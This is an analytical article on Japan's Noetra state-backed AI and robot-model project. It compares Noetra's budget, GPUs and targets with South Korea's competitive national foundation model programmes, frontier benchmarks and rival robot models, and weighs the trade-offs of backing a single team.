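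Independent scores for the current Sarashina and PLaMo models are hard to find. The Swallow Project, which tests language models in Japanese, added Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview to its leaderboard in February 2026, a month before the PLaMo test version came out. The best clue is how Motif 3, a model from the South Korean startup Motif Technologies, did in August on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of tests. It scored 47, which put it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). Any Japanese model on the index at the time must have scored lower.

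The leading models have improved since August. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on a different scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Both companies keep their models' sizes and weights secret. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only months behind. They are also large. Kimi K2, which China's Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters, more than twice as many as the 460-billion-parameter Sarashina.

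Sakana AI, another investor in Noetra, has tried to avoid this race. Its Fugu service, released on the same day as PLaMo 3.0 Prime, divides a task among other developers' models and combines their work. According to Asia Times, Sakana AI claims that Fugu beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at some planning, coding and testing tasks. But Fugu is slow, and by one assessment it costs up to five times as much as Claude Opus 4.8. It makes users less dependent on any single supplier, but would be of little use if several suppliers cut off access at once.

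### What can rival robot models already do?

Developers in the United States and China have tested models that move real robots, which Noetra's official targets don't require. These are some of the main results:

| Model | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1, Nvidia (March 2025) | About 2 billion parameters; one part interprets pictures and instructions, another generates movements | 77% average success on a real humanoid, against 46% for an older method |
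| Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind (March 2025) | Built on the Gemini 2.0 model, with extra training for long tasks | 79% average on long tasks, and 100% at packing a lunch box |
| GO-1, AgiBot, China (March 2025) | Plans in abstract actions learned partly from video, then turns them into robot commands | Over 60% on complex tasks |
| π*0.6, Physical Intelligence, US (November 2025) | A vision-language-action model that also learns from its own attempts | More than twice as many successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks |
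| Spirit v1.5, Spirit AI, China (January 2026) | A vision-language-action model with open weights | About 50% across 30 tabletop tasks |

The table can't be read as a ranking because the first four developers chose their own tasks and robots, and a company naturally picks tasks that suit its model. Spirit AI's result comes from RoboChallenge, a benchmark that runs different developers' models on the same set of real robots. Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0.5 reached about 43 percent on the same benchmark. Most of these developers have since released newer models, so the best scores today are probably higher.

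None of these success rates would be good enough for the milling factory. If its robot arm tried to pick up 1,000 brackets in a shift and succeeded 79 percent of the time, somebody would have to step in 210 times. Noetra therefore still has time to make a useful contribution, but its rivals have a large head start in learning why robots fail.

They may also have more data. Generalist, an American startup, said in November 2025 that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation and was adding 10,000 hours a week. The GENIAC datasets described earlier total about 32,000 hours, including film of people at work. At that pace, Generalist would collect as much in just over three weeks. Hours are a crude measure, and a model might learn things from Japanese recordings of skilled factory work that it couldn't learn from simpler tasks. Still, the comparison weakens the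 claim that Japan starts with an advantage in robot data.

The Japanese robot makers FANUC, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries also plan to use the Nvidia models mentioned earlier, for uses ranging from factory automation to elder care and surgical assistance, according to IDC. By March 2031, when Noetra's final model is due, their engineers will have spent almost five years writing software for Nvidia's models and collecting test results with them. Noetra's model will have to be clearly better than Nvidia's, or easy to combine with them, to persuade these companies to adopt it.

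### South Korea let its teams compete

South Korea began its national foundation model project in June 2025, with the goal of reaching at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The science ministry chose five teams and planned to eliminate them in rounds until two remained:

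| Date | Result | Teams left |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI go out; the ministry later adds Motif | 3, then 4 |
| August 2026 | Motif goes out | 3: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage |
| February 2027 (planned) | Final selection | 2 |

South Korea's programme is much cheaper than Japan's. TechCrunch put its total budget at 530 billion won (about $390 million) in September 2025, less than a sixth of the Japanese project's first-year budget. For the second half of 2026, each of the three remaining teams gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs. An official cited in 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, said that renting them for six months would cost about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won in all.

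The money has produced results. All four models in the second round scored 31 or more on the Artificial Analysis index. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in its previous model (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). SK Telecom reported that the model's average score on 14 tests had risen by 32 percentage points.

But the competition eliminated the team with the best score. Motif scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, well ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31, and it filed an objection (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry allotted 40 of 100 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert opinion and 25 to users, and only 25 of the 40 benchmark points came from the index. If the ministry converted the scores directly, Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index was worth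 four points in the competition, and slightly lower marks for usability could cancel that out.

This was a defensible choice if the government wanted models that people would use. It also shows how much depends on the scoring rules, a problem that will be just as serious for NEDO's yearly reviews.

### Why is Korea now pooling its resources?

In October, the Korean government announced a second programme that looks more like Japan's. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a frontier model, one that rivals the most capable in the world. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won is for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The call for applications was to open once parliament had passed the 2027 budget, and the selection was to follow around February (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어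 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*).

The Korean budget works out at about $290,000 per GPU, far more than the $70,000 to $100,000 that Tom's Hardware estimates for each of Noetra's 27,500 GPUs. The Korean figure probably includes buildings, electricity or several years of operation. At the rate the ministry calculated in August, 3.9 trillion won would rent 10,000 B200 GPUs for almost five years.

Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said companies and experts agreed that Korea had to concentrate its resources to keep up at the frontier. In an interview (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*), he called it unrealistic to match rich American companies, and he set the best Chinese open models as the goal. He also admitted that the elimination rounds had stigmatized the losers.

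Unlike Japan, Korea will require the participating companies to match state funding with private money. The state will also buy a stake so the public can share in any returns. At a parliamentary hearing covered in 서 (2026), *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, an opposition lawmaker put the total at 16 trillion won (about $12 billion), including 11 trillion from companies. That would be almost twice the Japanese project's expected five-year total. The lawmaker worried that such a sum could give one group a monopoly and put companies under pressure to invest. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that fear of favouritism was the reason for holding an open call instead of giving the work to the two winners of the first programme.

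### What does Japan gain and risk by backing one team?

Korea's change of plan supports Japan's decision to pool its resources. A single team can use all the chips for one large training run. If Noetra had to share its planned computer equally with four rivals, the 13-day run in the earlier example would take more than two months. Japan also has few engineers who have trained large models, and five teams would compete for the same people.

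By backing a single consortium, Japan mainly gives up the chance to discover an unexpectedly strong developer. Motif wasn't among Korea's original five teams and joined only because two of them had failed. It then built the model with the highest index score in the second round. If Korea's government had put everything into one consortium in 2025, it might never have discovered how good Motif was.

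A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose three teams each have a chance p of building a competitive model, independently of one another. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)³

If one large team had a 60 percent chance of success, three smaller teams with a 26 percent chance each would be equally likely to produce at least one success. Pooling the money is better if splitting it would push each team's chance below 26 percent. That might happen with frontier models, since a team with too few chips can't compete at all. It probably wouldn't happen with small robot models, which need much less computing. Having several teams is somewhat less valuable than this calculation suggests, because it treats them as independent when they would all suffer from the same shortage of data.

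With only one team in the project, reviewers also have no Japanese rival to compare it with. In Korea, officials could see that LG's large model was behind Motif's. NEDO will have to compare Noetra with foreign developers that have different budgets and goals, so Noetra will have a plausible excuse if it falls behind.

Japan still has some alternatives to Noetra. The AI Robot Association is building its own robot model, and GENIAC supports other developers. But Noetra is borrowing engineers from the teams behind Sarashina and PLaMo, which could slow development of the Japanese models most likely to serve as a backup. NEDO could preserve more alternatives by funding two or three small teams to build robot models on different designs, while leaving the big computer and the general model to Noetra.

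### Does a narrower aim make a smaller budget sufficient?

Defenders of the budget usually say Noetra doesn't need to spend as much as OpenAI because it isn't trying to compete with it. Asia Times describes the company's aims the same way. Bae has made a similar case for Korea's cheaper programme, writing, "Not all AI needed in industries has to be a massive frontier model."

Motif is the best evidence for this view. Ryu said the company had a small research staff, and the Korean state was supplying around 768 GPUs per team in the first half of 2026. Within about six months of joining, Motif had a model in the world's top ten. Noetra plans to have 27,500 newer GPUs. Robot models can be even smaller. GR00T N1 has about 2 billion parameters, and a company can train a model that size on a tiny fraction of Noetra's planned computer.

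However, Noetra's own plan isn't very narrow. Its first model, for reasoning, will compete directly with general models from abroad. LG AI Research, which has tried to do something similar, concluded that small models alone could not close the gap with the big technology companies and that it had to build much larger ones. GR00T N1 takes little compute to train partly because it starts from a vision-language model that somebody else had already trained on a huge amount of general data.

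Customers may not care that a model had a modest budget. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Korea University professor Lee Seong-yeob says he expects companies and public institutions to prefer a frontier model as soon as Korea has one. More than a year into the national programme, Bae acknowledged that many Korean workplaces were still using Chinese open-weight models, iNews24 reported. Noetra could meet all its targets and still find many workplaces using its rivals' models.

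The objection that the project is too small is convincing for general reasoning. The budget should be enough to match a good open model, as METI asks for in the first stage, but Noetra is unlikely to keep up with the leading developers for five years, even with twice the budget.

It is less convincing for robots, where recordings and testing are scarcer than chips. IDC points out that testing takes a long time wherever lives are at risk, and more GPUs won't shorten it much. But the state can afford recordings. If an hour of robot data cost 50,000 yen, including the operator, equipment and checking, 270,000 hours like Generalist's would cost 13.5 billion yen, about 3.5 percent of the first-year budget. The hourly cost is only an assumption, but even if it were tripled, the total would be little more than a tenth of that budget. Korea has set aside 17 percent of its frontier money for training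 data. Japan has not published a comparable figure for Noetra, though it would be a better guide to the project's chances with robots than the number of GPUs.
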